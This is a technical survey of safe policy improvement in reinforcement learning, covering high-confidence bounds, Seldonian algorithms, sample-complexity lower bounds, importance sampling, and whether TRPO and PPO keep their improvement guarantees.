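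Thomas renamed the method "safe policy improvement" in the dissertation because the original name wrongly implied that it improves the policy with high confidence. Conservative policy iteration guarantees high-confidence improvement with an amount of data fixed in advance, if the current policy is far enough from optimal. Thomas calls this a desirable property that his methods lack.

### Splitting the data or dividing δ

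A simpler algorithm would use all the data to compute a lower bound for every policy and return the policy with the highest bound. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and found error rates well above δ. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the true figure may be lower, but the search favors policies whose performance the data happen to overestimate.

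Another solution is to divide δ among the candidate policies, using the union bound. A method can then use every trajectory both to choose a policy and to test it, but it needs more trajectories as the number of policies the search could return grows. The table applies Hoeffding's inequality to returns between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.05.

| Policies to choose from | Trajectories with the union bound | Trajectories with a split |
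|---|---|---|
| 2 | 738 | 750 |
| 27 | 1,259 | 750 |
| 4¹⁵ (fixed moves in the gridworld) | 4,759 | 750 |
| 2^640,000 (a 20,000-parameter network) | 89 million | 750 |

Importance weights would raise the numbers in both columns, but the ratio between them stays the same for a given range of returns. The split needs fewer trajectories once there are three or more policies, but the search then uses only 150 of the 750 trajectories and may choose a poor policy. The union bound can be the better option when the list of candidates is short and there is little data. Thomas left this question for future work.

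### Results on three problems

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" only if its guarantee holds no matter how the user tunes the algorithm and assumes nothing except that the environment is a stable Markov decision process, possibly with some of the state hidden. High-confidence policy improvement is safe by this definition when it uses the capped-return bound, but only "semi-safe" when it uses Student's t-test or the BCa bootstrap, because those bounds are approximate.

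In all the experiments, δ was 0.05 and the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, the guarantee allows a policy slightly worse than the initial one.

The mountain car experiment ran the algorithm 100 times at each of four dataset sizes: 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. With the exact bound, the algorithm never changed the policy at 50 trajectories but improved it at 900. At 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The smallest number sufficient for the exact bound may be below 900, since the paper plots no size between 200 and 900. The paper also reports, without showing the results, that cross-validation lowered the requirement to 400. With the bootstrap, the algorithm could improve the policy with as few as 50 trajectories.

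The second problem was the 4 × 4 gridworld from their test of conservative policy iteration. The initial policy's performance was 0.22. When Thomas reran the experiment for the dissertation with better forms of importance sampling, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy after 50 trajectories, but every version improved the policy after 700. Cross-validation helped the exact bound considerably but slightly reduced performance with the bootstrap at 700 trajectories, probably because it restricted the search more than necessary.

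The third problem used data from the Fortune 20 company to simulate visitors to a website. Thomas and colleagues plotted results for up to 3,000 visitors, a range they chose to include the number the exact bound required. The dissertation reports a larger version with 10,000 to 100,000 visitors. According to its text, the bootstrap needed as few as 1,000 visitors, but the smallest dataset in the plot has 10,000.

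Thomas also tested a single fixed candidate on 100,000 simulated visits, 90% generated by the current policy and 10% by a random policy. The current policy's click rate was 0.432%, and the exact lower bound for the candidate was 0.447%. The candidate's true rate was about 0.496%, so the test certified a 3% improvement when the real one was 15%. The earlier test on a similar website needed 2 million trajectories to certify any improvement for a candidate that was 12% better. Better importance sampling probably explains part of the difference, though the tests used different policies.

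These numbers depend heavily on the problem. Thomas's first experiments used Hoeffding's inequality and ordinary importance sampling, and they needed millions of trajectories to get a useful bound even for a problem with two states and two actions. He cautions that the methods remain impractical for many problems, especially when trajectories are long or the candidate policy is very different from the behaviour policy.

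### Repeated improvement and an erratum

Daedalus is a version of the algorithm that improves a policy repeatedly. It collects a batch of trajectories, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy approved so far, Daedalus uses it to collect the next batch.

Better policies generate more useful data, so repeating the algorithm can improve on running it once. With 200 mountain car trajectories and an approximate bound, the one-off version reached a performance of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86. However, the performance floor in these experiments stayed at the initial policy's level, so the guarantee allows a later policy to be worse than the one it replaces, as long as it is no worse than the first.

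Each round approves a bad policy with probability at most δ, so the probability of approving at least one over k rounds is at most min(1, kδ). The 2015 paper gave this bound as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The dissertation already had the correct formula.

The correction weakens the guarantee for the paper's own experiments. Mountain car used batches of 50 trajectories, so a run of 900 has 18 rounds, and the bound on the total failure probability is 90% instead of 10%. The gridworld runs had 14 rounds, which gives 70%. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 60% and 51%. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the smaller bound still holds. To keep the total at 5% over 18 rounds, each test would need δ = 0.0028, which roughly doubles the data required by Hoeffding's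 inequality.

Daedalus empties the test set whenever it adopts a new policy. This protects the guarantee but discards most of the data, so Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the data. The test set then grows with every round, which shrinks the margins.

The drawback is that the test data can influence which policies the algorithm later tests on the same data. The first test set helps decide whether a new policy replaces the initial one. The policy in use generates the next training data, which determine the next candidate, and Daedalus2 tests that candidate partly on the first test set. The weighted returns may then be biased estimates of the candidate's performance. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to choose which approved policy to run.

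Thomas and colleagues argue that the influence is small, because it passes mainly through a yes-or-no result, and that the exact bound is conservative enough to compensate for it. This is plausible for the capped-return bound, which made no errors in their simulations with a gamma distribution, but less convincing for the bootstrap, whose error rate there had already reached the 5% allowed. With the capped-return bound, Daedalus2 has an exact guarantee for each round until the policy first changes, but no version of Daedalus2 has a proven guarantee after that.

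The algorithms never approved a bad policy in the gridworld or on the website, and on mountain car they did so less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the permitted 5%. The website result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten runs. A method that failed in 5% of runs would have no errors in ten runs about 60% of the time. The fixed floor made mistakes less likely, because once the policy had improved, most new candidates probably performed well above it.

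### Choosing what counts as harm

A treatment policy can improve a patient's average blood sugar while causing more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. A floor on average return does not prevent this. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to let users define the harm themselves. The user provides a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm has to satisfy

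Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The counterpart of a semi-safe algorithm is called quasi-Seldonian. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the floor minus the policy's performance. The framework also covers tasks outside reinforcement learning, such as predicting students' grades while limiting the difference in average error between men and women.

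Several of these algorithms split the data 20 to 80, as before. The t-test versions double the predicted margin during the search, because a candidate that barely seems good enough on the training set often fails the test.

The reinforcement learning example concerns insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each trajectory is one day for one simulated patient. A formula with two adjustable parameters sets the dose before each meal, and the system draws new parameter values every day from a range a physician chose. The algorithm considers 27 candidates, each of which draws from a different quarter of that range. It may return a candidate only if, with high confidence, low blood sugar will not become more common.

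With only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues used the union bound and tested all of them on the same data. They divided δ = 0.05 into 28 equal shares, one for each candidate and one for an upper bound on the current policy's performance. In 200 simulated runs at each dataset size, the algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, often after about 75 days, and always after about 180 days. No returned policy increased low blood sugar.

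A comparison algorithm had no safety test and chose the candidate with the highest estimated return. On small datasets, it often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. It needed about 75 days of data to be safe in 95% of runs. The algorithm with the safety test began to approve policies regularly at roughly the same point, so the test caused little delay in this example.

The design of the experiment explains part of this efficiency. The random choice happens once a day, so there is no long product of importance weights. A day counts towards a candidate if that day's parameters fall in the candidate's region, and 180 days provide about 45 for each. Thomas and colleagues also used a model of a similar patient to reduce the variance of the estimates. Without the model, the algorithm's error rate was higher but still well under 5%.

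The other reason is that the t-test makes the guarantee approximate. The main article calls this algorithm Seldonian, but its supplement correctly calls it quasi-Seldonian.

An exact guarantee would take far longer. The measure of low blood sugar could reach about 7.2 in one day if blood sugar fell to zero, but its average varies by only about 0.1 across the physician's range. Even with a generous margin of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 16,000 days in each candidate's region, or 65,000 days (180 years) in total. Gaffke's bound, which was still unproved in 2019, would reduce the total to about five years if the results hardly varied from day to day, but it would require more time if they varied more.

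The constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the returned policies often increased the time patients spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues replaced the original measure with the fraction of the day spent below a threshold, the algorithm needed more data. They suggest that this measure carries less information because it is zero whenever blood sugar stays above the threshold. A later project from the same group, listed on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* page, estimates the variance of a policy's returns with high confidence, which could support limits on how much returns vary as well as on their average.

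### A guarantee for automated driving

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies high-confidence policy improvement to a simulated car. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, generates each new driving policy. In every round, the current policy drives 39 trajectories, 13 for training and 26 for testing. The planner adopts the new policy if the 90% lower bound on its performance, computed with the BCa bootstrap, is higher than the current policy's estimated performance. Hu and colleagues say this guarantees "monotonic performance enhancement", meaning that every update improves the policy.

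In simulation, the planner's final return was 44.7% higher than that of ordinary PPO when a truck suddenly cut in, and 108.2% higher when the car in front braked hard. Its return rose steadily during training, while PPO's fluctuated. Raising the confidence level from 70% to 90% led to fewer but more reliable updates.

However, the guarantee is approximate and weaker than the paper suggests. The bootstrap can miss rare failures, which matter a lot in driving. If 2% of trajectories end in a collision, a batch of 26 has a 59% chance of containing none, and importance sampling cannot detect a danger that is missing from the data.

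The planner adds another error by estimating the current policy's performance from the same test trajectories without allowing for uncertainty in that estimate. The diabetes algorithm used an upper bound instead. The 90% confidence also applies to each round separately, so the union bound on the probability of at least one bad update reaches 100% after ten rounds.

The planner handles its test data soundly. Like the original Daedalus, it discards the test set after adopting a new policy. It keeps the set after rejecting a candidate, which does no harm because the test data are not used to train the next candidate.

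Hu and colleagues do not report how often the test approved a worse policy, so the steady learning curves are the main evidence that it worked. Those curves show total return, but the scores for comfort and risk fell early in training before recovering. The trained planner had no collisions in 100 test episodes of each emergency, though its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

An exact bound would have made updates harder to accept in 2024. With 26 trajectories, the capped-return bound has a margin of at least 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few updates could improve performance by more than that. With returns rescaled to that range, Gaffke's bound would lower the estimate by as little as 8.5% if the weighted returns were nearly equal, and by more if they varied. Using Gaffke's bound would make the lower bound in each round exact, but the planner would still need an allowance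 for the current policy's performance and a smaller δ to cover repeated updates.

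## How much of the requirement would remain with a perfect proof?

A guarantee can require a lot of data because its proof is loose or because the problem is hard. Lower bounds help to separate the two causes. A lower bound is a theorem that no method can meet a certain guarantee with less than a given amount of data. No better proof can reduce the requirement below that amount, but any excess may come from a loose proof.

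### Telling a small gain from none

The simplest lower bound concerns a test of a single candidate policy. Suppose the floor is 0.28 and the candidate either performs exactly at the floor or beats it by Δ = 0.02. Returns are normally distributed with variance σ² = 0.01. The test must reject the candidate in the first case and approve it in the second, with an error probability of at most δ in each.

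The two cases produce very similar data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast observations reveal which of two distributions produced them. For two normal distributions with the same variance, each observation contributes Δ²/(2σ²), and the contributions of n independent observations add up to nΔ²/(2σ²). Chen and colleagues give a standard lemma: if the total divergence is at most β, every test has an error probability of at least exp(−β)/4 in one of the two cases. A test with both error rates at or below δ therefore requires

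exp( −nΔ²/(2σ²) )/4 ≤ δ,

and solving for n yields

n ≥ (2σ²/Δ²) × ln( 1/(4δ) ).

With δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 5, or about 81 trajectories.

The lower bound is a little loose. For normal returns with a known variance, the best possible test compares the sample average with the midpoint, 0.29, and both of its error rates reach 5% at 271 trajectories, which is therefore the true requirement. With the 68 trajectories of the earlier example, the margin shrinks to 0.02, but a candidate with a true gain of 0.02 passes only half the time. It needs four times as many trajectories to pass 95% of the time.

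The table applies the same standard to a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. All figures are numbers of trajectories, with σ² = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| True gain Δ | Lower bound for any test | Best test for normal returns | Hoeffding's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 44 | 771 |
| 0.02 | 81 | 271 | 4,819 |
| 0.01 | 322 | 1,083 | 19,276 |
| 0.001 | 32,189 | 108,222 | 1.9 million |

Hoeffding's test needs about 18 times as much data as the best test in every row, because it doesn't use the variance. About 94% of its requirement is therefore avoidable in this example. The remaining 6% grows as 1/Δ² for every method as the improvement Δ shrinks. If the best available policy improves on the baseline by only 0.001, no method can reliably detect the improvement from 10,000 trajectories.

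### Learning a policy from a simulator

Searching for a good policy is harder than testing one. Theorists usually start with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair, as often as the user likes. This removes the problem of missing data. A result is "minimax optimal" if its sample size grows at the same rate as a lower bound for the hardest problem of a given size. For a simulator, the minimax rate for the total number of samples is

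|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach 1/(1 − γ), and ε is the permitted distance from optimal on that scale. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a permitted loss of ζ, the rate becomes 1/((1 − γ)ζ²) samples per state-action pair.

Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, derives this rate by improving a simple proof in stages. The simple proof, like the one behind the SPIBB threshold, guarantees accurate values for all policies at once and requires a number of samples per pair proportional to |S|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Planning, however, only requires estimating the average of one fixed function, the optimal value of the next state. The factor |S| drops out because a single average needs no union bound over 2^|S| sets of states.

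A second improvement is to replace Hoeffding's inequality with one that uses the variance. The uncertainties in the next state's value along a trajectory add up to the variance of the return, which has a fixed limit, so the value can be very uncertain at some steps but not at every step. Using this limit removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The remaining obstacle is that the learned policy depends on the same data as the estimated model. To handle this, Chen and colleagues build copies of the model for each state, leaving out that state's data. Each copy assumes a different value for the omitted state, taken from a grid of N + 1 values, where N is the number of samples per pair. One copy is always very close to the full model, and because it is independent of the omitted data, the usual inequalities apply.

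### How far apart the optimal bounds lie

For the 100-state problem with 4 actions and γ = 0.95, an accuracy of ζ = 0.03 gives 1/((1 − γ)ζ²) = 22,222. The upper and lower bounds multiply this number by very different constants.

Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound with a family of problems that are hard to tell apart. In the simplest one, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step until the process moves to state 2, which gives no reward and has no exit. At these settings, the chance of moving to state 2 is 1.75% per step in one version and 1.16% in the other, and performance is 0.75 and 0.82 respectively. An estimate within 0.03 of the truth would show which version is real, so it requires at least as much data as the best test between them.

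Their proof states a constant of 0.003, which gives 67 samples. With 67 or fewer samples, any estimator has a more than 10% chance of being off by more than 0.03 in at least one of the versions. Calculating the best test's error rates directly gives about 2,700 samples. The proof's figure is about 40 times smaller because it uses approximations that keep the algebra simple.

The proof of the theorem for larger problems has a constant of ln(|S||A|/4)/4096. For 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 25 samples per state-action pair, below which every method fails with a probability of at least 1/4 on some problem. A direct calculation again gives a much larger number. Suppose 99 states each have one action with a 1.48% chance of falling into the dead end and three with a 1.75% chance. Choosing a wrong action lowers the expected return by 0.03. To choose correctly in all 99 states with probability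 0.9, a method must have an error rate of at most about 0.1% in each, which takes about 50,000 samples per pair.

The upper bound leaves its constant unstated, but the proof contains nearly all the numbers needed to recover it. With δ = 0.1, they give about 19 million samples per pair, compared with 1.1 billion from the SPIBB formula at the same accuracy. Part of the difference arises because the sharper analysis assumes known rewards. The hardest problem of this size therefore requires between 50,000 and 19 million samples per pair. The two "matching" bounds as printed are further apart, at 25 samples and 19 million samples.

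Both bounds also require a policy that is near-optimal from every starting state. Safe policy improvement concerns average performance over the starting states, which can be easier to guarantee. In the example with 99 states, even the worst choices lower the average by no more than 0.03.

### The range of ε

An optimality theorem may hold only for some values of ε. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues requires γ ≥ 2/3 and ε < 1/(32(1 − γ)), which means a loss of less than about 3.1% of the range of returns. It does not apply to the 10% loss that Wienhöft and colleagues allowed in their 100-state example, so the calculation above uses 3%.

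Upper bounds used to require more data before their optimal rate applied. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this minimum the "burn-in cost". For simulators, *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that some earlier analyses needed more than |S||A|/(1 − γ)³ samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 8,000 samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.95 and a million at γ = 0.99.

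A burn-in cost amounts to a limit on ε. If the burn-in cost is 1/(1 − γ)³, the optimal rate of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) exceeds it only when ε is below 1, which is a loss of less than 5% of the range of returns at γ = 0.95 and less than 1% at γ = 0.99. A user willing to accept a 10% loss therefore got no benefit from the optimal rate. The November 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues has the latest version of the theorem, which covers every ε up to the full range of returns and applies to ordinary planning in the estimated model. Earlier proofs without the burn-in cost required adding small random changes to the rewards.

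### Fixed data and coverage

A hospital working only from old records cannot collect more samples of a rare treatment. When the data are fixed, a coverage coefficient C* replaces the number of actions in the rate. C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the optimal rate for tasks with H steps as H³|S|C*/ε² trajectories, for any ε up to H.

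If the website's adverts do not affect which states visitors reach, C* depends only on how often the behaviour policy shows the best advert. C* is 2 if the policy shows that advert half the time, 1.11 at 90%, and 100 at 1%. If the policy never shows the best advert, C* is infinite, and no amount of data is enough. Fixed data from a good behaviour policy can therefore be more efficient than data from a simulator that samples every action equally.

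The proofs use pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. Jamieson, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, works out a version with explicit constants. With n samples of a state-action pair at a given step, the allowance is

b = H × √( ln(8|S||A|H/δ) / (2n) ).

The learned policy's loss is then at most twice the sum of these allowances along the optimal policy's path. Without pessimism, the bound includes a second sum along the learned policy's path, which may pass through states with very little data.

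For ten pages, 50 equally common states, 2 adverts, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 5% of the range, Jamieson's bound requires about 776,000 samples of each pair on the optimal path at each step. If the behaviour policy shows each advert half the time, each pair appears in 1% of the trajectories at each step, so the bound requires 78 million trajectories. That is about 190 times the 400,000 given by H³|S|C*/ε². The difference comes from constants, a logarithm and an extra factor of H from using Hoeffding's inequality.

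The same proof works with any other policy in place of the optimal one, and the baseline is a natural choice. Suppose the baseline policy shows advert A on only 1% of pages, but A is always the better advert. Guaranteeing a policy within 5% of optimal takes 3.9 billion trajectories. Guaranteeing one that is at most 5% worse than the baseline takes 47 million, because the baseline generated the data, so the data cover its behaviour well. Keeping the baseline would need no data, but the pessimistic method also searches for a better policy, and it limits the possible loss even where the data cover the optimal policy poorly.

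*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that earlier methods for fixed data also had enormous burn-in costs, and removes those costs without complicated techniques. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) present an upper bound for the full range of ε and a lower bound for ε up to 1/(42(1 − γ)), which is 2.4% of that range. Their version of the coverage coefficient limits the influence of very common state-action pairs. As with the simulator, "optimal" refers to the growth rate.

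### Why long trajectories are expensive

In importance sampling, the weights measure something similar to a coverage coefficient. Suppose the behaviour policy shows advert A with probability 0.5 on every page and the candidate shows it with probability 0.9. Each page then multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. This factor averages 1, but its second moment, the average of its square, is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. The factors are independent, so their second moments multiply, and the weight of a trajectory of H pages has a second moment of 1.64^H. That is about 141 for 10 pages and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ for 50.

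Computing the candidate's performance from an estimated model can avoid this growth. Jamieson bounds the mean squared error of such a model-based estimate, to a first approximation, by

H² × Σ w²/N,

where w is the probability that the candidate visits a given pair at a given step, N is the number of samples of that pair at that step, and the sum runs over all steps and pairs. If adverts do not affect which states visitors reach, every step contributes 1.64 divided by the number of trajectories. The contributions add up instead of multiplying.

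The table shows how many trajectories are needed for a margin of 0.02 at δ = 0.05, with returns between 0 and 1. For importance sampling, it assumes every session has a return of 0.3. Both columns use the normal approximation, so neither is an exact guarantee.

| Pages | Second moment of the weight | Importance sampling | Model-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 141 | 85,000 | 111,000 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 12 million | 222,000 |
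| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 34 trillion | 555,000 |

Marginalised importance sampling achieves a similar saving by reweighting individual steps. It weights each step by the ratio of how often the two policies visit that state-action pair at that step, instead of multiplying the ratios for all past actions. The method has to estimate these visit ratios, which is difficult when there are many states.

Both approaches combine data from different histories that lead to the same state, so they rely on the Markov assumption. If visitors get tired of advert A after seeing it three times and the state does not record this, the estimates stay biased however much data the website collects. Ordinary importance sampling does not have this bias as long as the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, so the guarantees of Thomas and colleagues still hold when part of the state is hidden.

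In some problems, the exponential growth would remain even with a perfect proof. Suppose a visitor buys something only after seeing advert A on every page. Over 10 pages, the candidate shows this sequence to 35% of visitors and the behaviour policy shows it to one in 1,024. Over 50 pages, the behaviour policy shows it to about one visitor in 10¹⁵, and no method can estimate the value of a sequence that the data do not contain. A model-based method would need a state recording whether every advert so far was A. That state is as rare as the sequence, and its term in Jamieson's formula grows by a factor of 1.62 per page.

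### Estimating only the difference

A website choosing between two policies needs to know only the difference in their performance. If the policies treat 97% of visitors identically, those visitors contribute nothing to the difference, and measuring their behaviour twice wastes data. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much this idea reduces the data needed.

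In the main example from Narang and colleagues, the first action leads to one of three states. The two policies differ in only two of these states, which a run reaches with a total probability of at most 3ε. Estimating each policy separately takes a number of trajectories that grows as H/ε², while the main term for their method is 3H/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 20,000 and 600 trajectories for ε = 0.01 and H = 2. Narang and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least (1/ε) × ln(1/(2.4δ)) trajectories on average, which is 212 for the same ε and δ = 0.05.

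This lower bound exists because estimating the differences in action values is not quite enough. One policy earns its reward in the first of the two states and the other in the second, so the better policy depends on which state comes up more often, even though both policies act identically on the step that determines the state. In problems with a single decision per visitor, learning how often each kind of visitor appears requires no significant extra data.

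The PERP algorithm picks a reference policy and runs it to learn how often it reaches each state. It then collects data on the states and actions where other policies deviate from the reference, estimates the differences, and discards policies that are clearly worse. It repeats these steps, halving the tolerance each time.

The saving is smaller under the full theorem, which adds a term that grows as 1/ε^(5/3), multiplied by an unspecified polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. Narang and colleagues call this term lower-order, which is correct when the main terms grow as 1/ε². In their own example, however, the main term grows only as 1/ε, so the added term dominates when ε is small enough. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε^(5/3) is about 2,150 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The difference is less than a factor of five, and the unspecified polynomial could cancel it.

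The idea suits safe policy improvement particularly well, because a baseline that has been in use for years is a reference policy with plenty of data. Narang and colleagues show that the term for learning the reference policy's behaviour then disappears from the bound. In the example, the remaining main term is at most 15 for any ε, before factors for the number of steps and logarithms. But PERP must collect its own exploratory data, so the result does not transfer directly to a fixed dataset. The algorithm also goes through the policies one by one, which is impractical for large policy classes.

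### Finding an improvement or proving that one exists

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares three tasks: finding the optimal policy, finding an improving policy, and determining whether an improving policy exists. Each task is at least as hard as the next, because the optimal policy is an improvement if any policy is, and finding an improving policy shows that one exists.

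The model has k types of people and two treatments, with n outcomes for each combination of type and treatment. An improving policy has to beat both giving everyone the first treatment and giving everyone the second. The algorithm may decline to answer, but it must give a wrong answer with probability at most δ. The sample complexity is the n at which it also declines with probability at most δ.

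For both finding the optimal policy and finding an improving one, the upper and lower bounds are

n = 8σ² ln(2k/δ)/τ² and n = σ² ln(1/(6δ))/(2τ²),

where τ is the smallest treatment effect that the algorithm has to recognise and σ² is the largest variance of the difference between two single outcomes, one under each treatment. With 50 types, σ² = 0.01, τ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 1,521 outcomes per combination and the lower bound is 16. Bastani and colleagues say the bounds match up to constants, but the upper bound also grows with ln k, and the lower bound does not.

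Finding the optimal policy requires an effect of at least τ for every type of person. Finding an improvement requires only that one type benefits by that much from the first treatment and another from the second. If the smallest effect among the 50 types is 0.001, the upper bound for the optimal policy rises to about 608,000, while the bound for an improving policy can stay at 1,521. If the treatments work equally well for one type, finding the optimal policy becomes impossible, because the algorithm can never be confident which treatment is better for that type. Accepting a slightly suboptimal policy would remove much of this gap, since choosing the wrong treatment for a type with a tiny effect barely worsens the policy.

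Proving that an improvement exists can be easier still, because a test can pool weak evidence from many types. Suppose there are a million types, each with one estimated effect. The treatment harms 990,000 of them, but their estimates are so noisy that each is practically as likely to be positive as negative. The other 10,000 types benefit by half a standard error. If no type benefited, at most 500,000 estimates would be positive on average, with a standard deviation of 500. Here the expected number is about 501,900, almost four standard deviations higher, so some types very probably benefit. A few precisely measured types that the treatment clearly harms would complete the proof that treating people differently is better than treating everyone the same.

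Identifying the types that benefit is much harder. Among estimates more than four standard errors above zero, about 31 come from types that the treatment harms and only two from types that benefit. Treating these types would therefore do more harm than good, and raising the cut-off does not help.

Bastani and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for a related example. When k is sufficiently large, one outcome per combination is enough to show that an improvement exists, but the number needed per combination to find an improvement grows as a power of k. That power is less than 1/16, so the growth factor is below 2.4 even for a million types.

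The theorem also covers only "monotone" algorithms. If these treat one type, they must also treat every type whose estimated effect, in standard errors, is at least as large. The algorithm is given each type's noise level, and in the theorem's example, the types that benefit all share one noise level. An algorithm without the restriction could therefore group types by noise level before looking at the outcomes, test the average effect in each group, and treat the whole group that benefits. With enough types, this would find an improving policy from a single outcome per combination, so the gap would disappear in this example.

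## Do widely used training algorithms keep the guarantee?

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two of the best-known training algorithms in reinforcement learning, descend from conservative policy iteration and keep its idea of changing the policy in small steps. However, their usual steps are much larger than the improvement theorem allows, and neither algorithm comes with a failure probability or a sample size that guarantees improvement.

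### A penalty of 39,600

Conservative policy iteration can only mix the current policy with another one, which is awkward when the policy is a neural network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended its improvement theorem to any new policy:

ρ(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × D_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

L is the new policy's performance as predicted from the old policy's advantages, assuming both policies visit the same states. D_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state. Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, not an accuracy. Returns are not rescaled, so with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, they can reach 100. At this γ, C is 39,600ε.

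Suppose a website with γ = 0.99 shows adverts A and B equally often, and in every state A has an advantage of ε and B of −ε. The adverts don't affect what visitors do later. Raising the probability of A by x raises L by 200εx, because the policy gains 2εx per step over an effective horizon of 100. The KL divergence is about 2x², so the penalty is 79,200εx². The bound is highest at x = 0.00126, which raises A's share from 50% to 50.13%.

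The guaranteed gain from this step is 0.126ε, while always showing A would gain 100ε. The steps shrink as A becomes more common, and reaching a share of 99% takes about 1,550 updates. Such small steps are unnecessary here, because the penalty accounts for changes in the visited states and the adverts cause none. C is also larger than it needs to be. Pinsker's inequality, a standard relation between KL divergence and differences in probability, would halve it and double the first step to 0.25 percentage points.

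### What the working algorithm changes

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that C leads to "prohibitively small steps", and their practical algorithm departs from the theorem in three ways.

The first change replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which was 0.01 in the robot experiments. The paper calls this limit δ, but it is not a failure probability. The website could then move from 50% to 57% in one update, 56 times further than before. For that step the predicted gain is 14ε and the theorem's penalty is 396ε, so the theorem only excludes a fall of more than 382ε. This bound is vacuous because each step loses at most ε, so performance cannot fall by more than 100ε anyway.

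TRPO also limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this does not enforce the limit the theory needs. A divergence of 10 at a state that accounts for 0.1% of visits adds only 0.01 to the average. At that state, the probability of an action the old policy always took can fall to 0.005%.

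*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that a limit d on the average divergence still bounds the worst possible fall in performance. The bound is √(2d) × γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute average advantage of the new policy in any state. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400M, but the fall can never exceed 100M anyway. The bound rules out some of the possible falls only if d is below about 0.00005.

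The last change is that the algorithm estimates advantages from data without allowing for error, while the theorem assumes they are exact. Schulman and colleagues remark that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over, but they leave it out for simplicity. Without it, there is no δ and no way to calculate how many trajectories would guarantee improvement.

TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Schulman and colleagues could constrain the largest divergence on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and the constraint slowed learning slightly there. They conclude that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". The learning curves behind this conclusion are averages over five runs, and an average can rise while individual runs fall.

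### Clipping

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one and multiplies r by the estimated advantage. With the usual clip range of 0.2, making a good action more likely stops improving the training objective once r exceeds 1.2, and making a bad action less likely stops improving it once r drops below 0.8. For example, if a good advert was shown half the time, raising its probability above 60% in one update doesn't improve the objective any further.

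Schulman and colleagues correctly describe the clipped objective as a lower bound, but it bounds the predicted performance L, which can be too high because it ignores changes in the visited states. Clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability further, but the policy can still leave the range because updates for other actions change the same network parameters. *Mirror Learning* (2022) cites evidence that PPO fails to constrain the size of its updates, but adds that PPO still stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks.

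The argument for clipping came from experiments. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy scoring 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Fixed KL penalties between 0.3 and 10 averaged 0.62 to 0.72. PPO's objective is an average per step, so the matching theoretical penalty is C(1 − γ), or 396ε at γ = 0.99. If the largest advantage, ε, is 1, that is about 40 times the largest penalty tested. The better "sample complexity" claimed for PPO in the PPO paper refers to faster learning in experiments like these.

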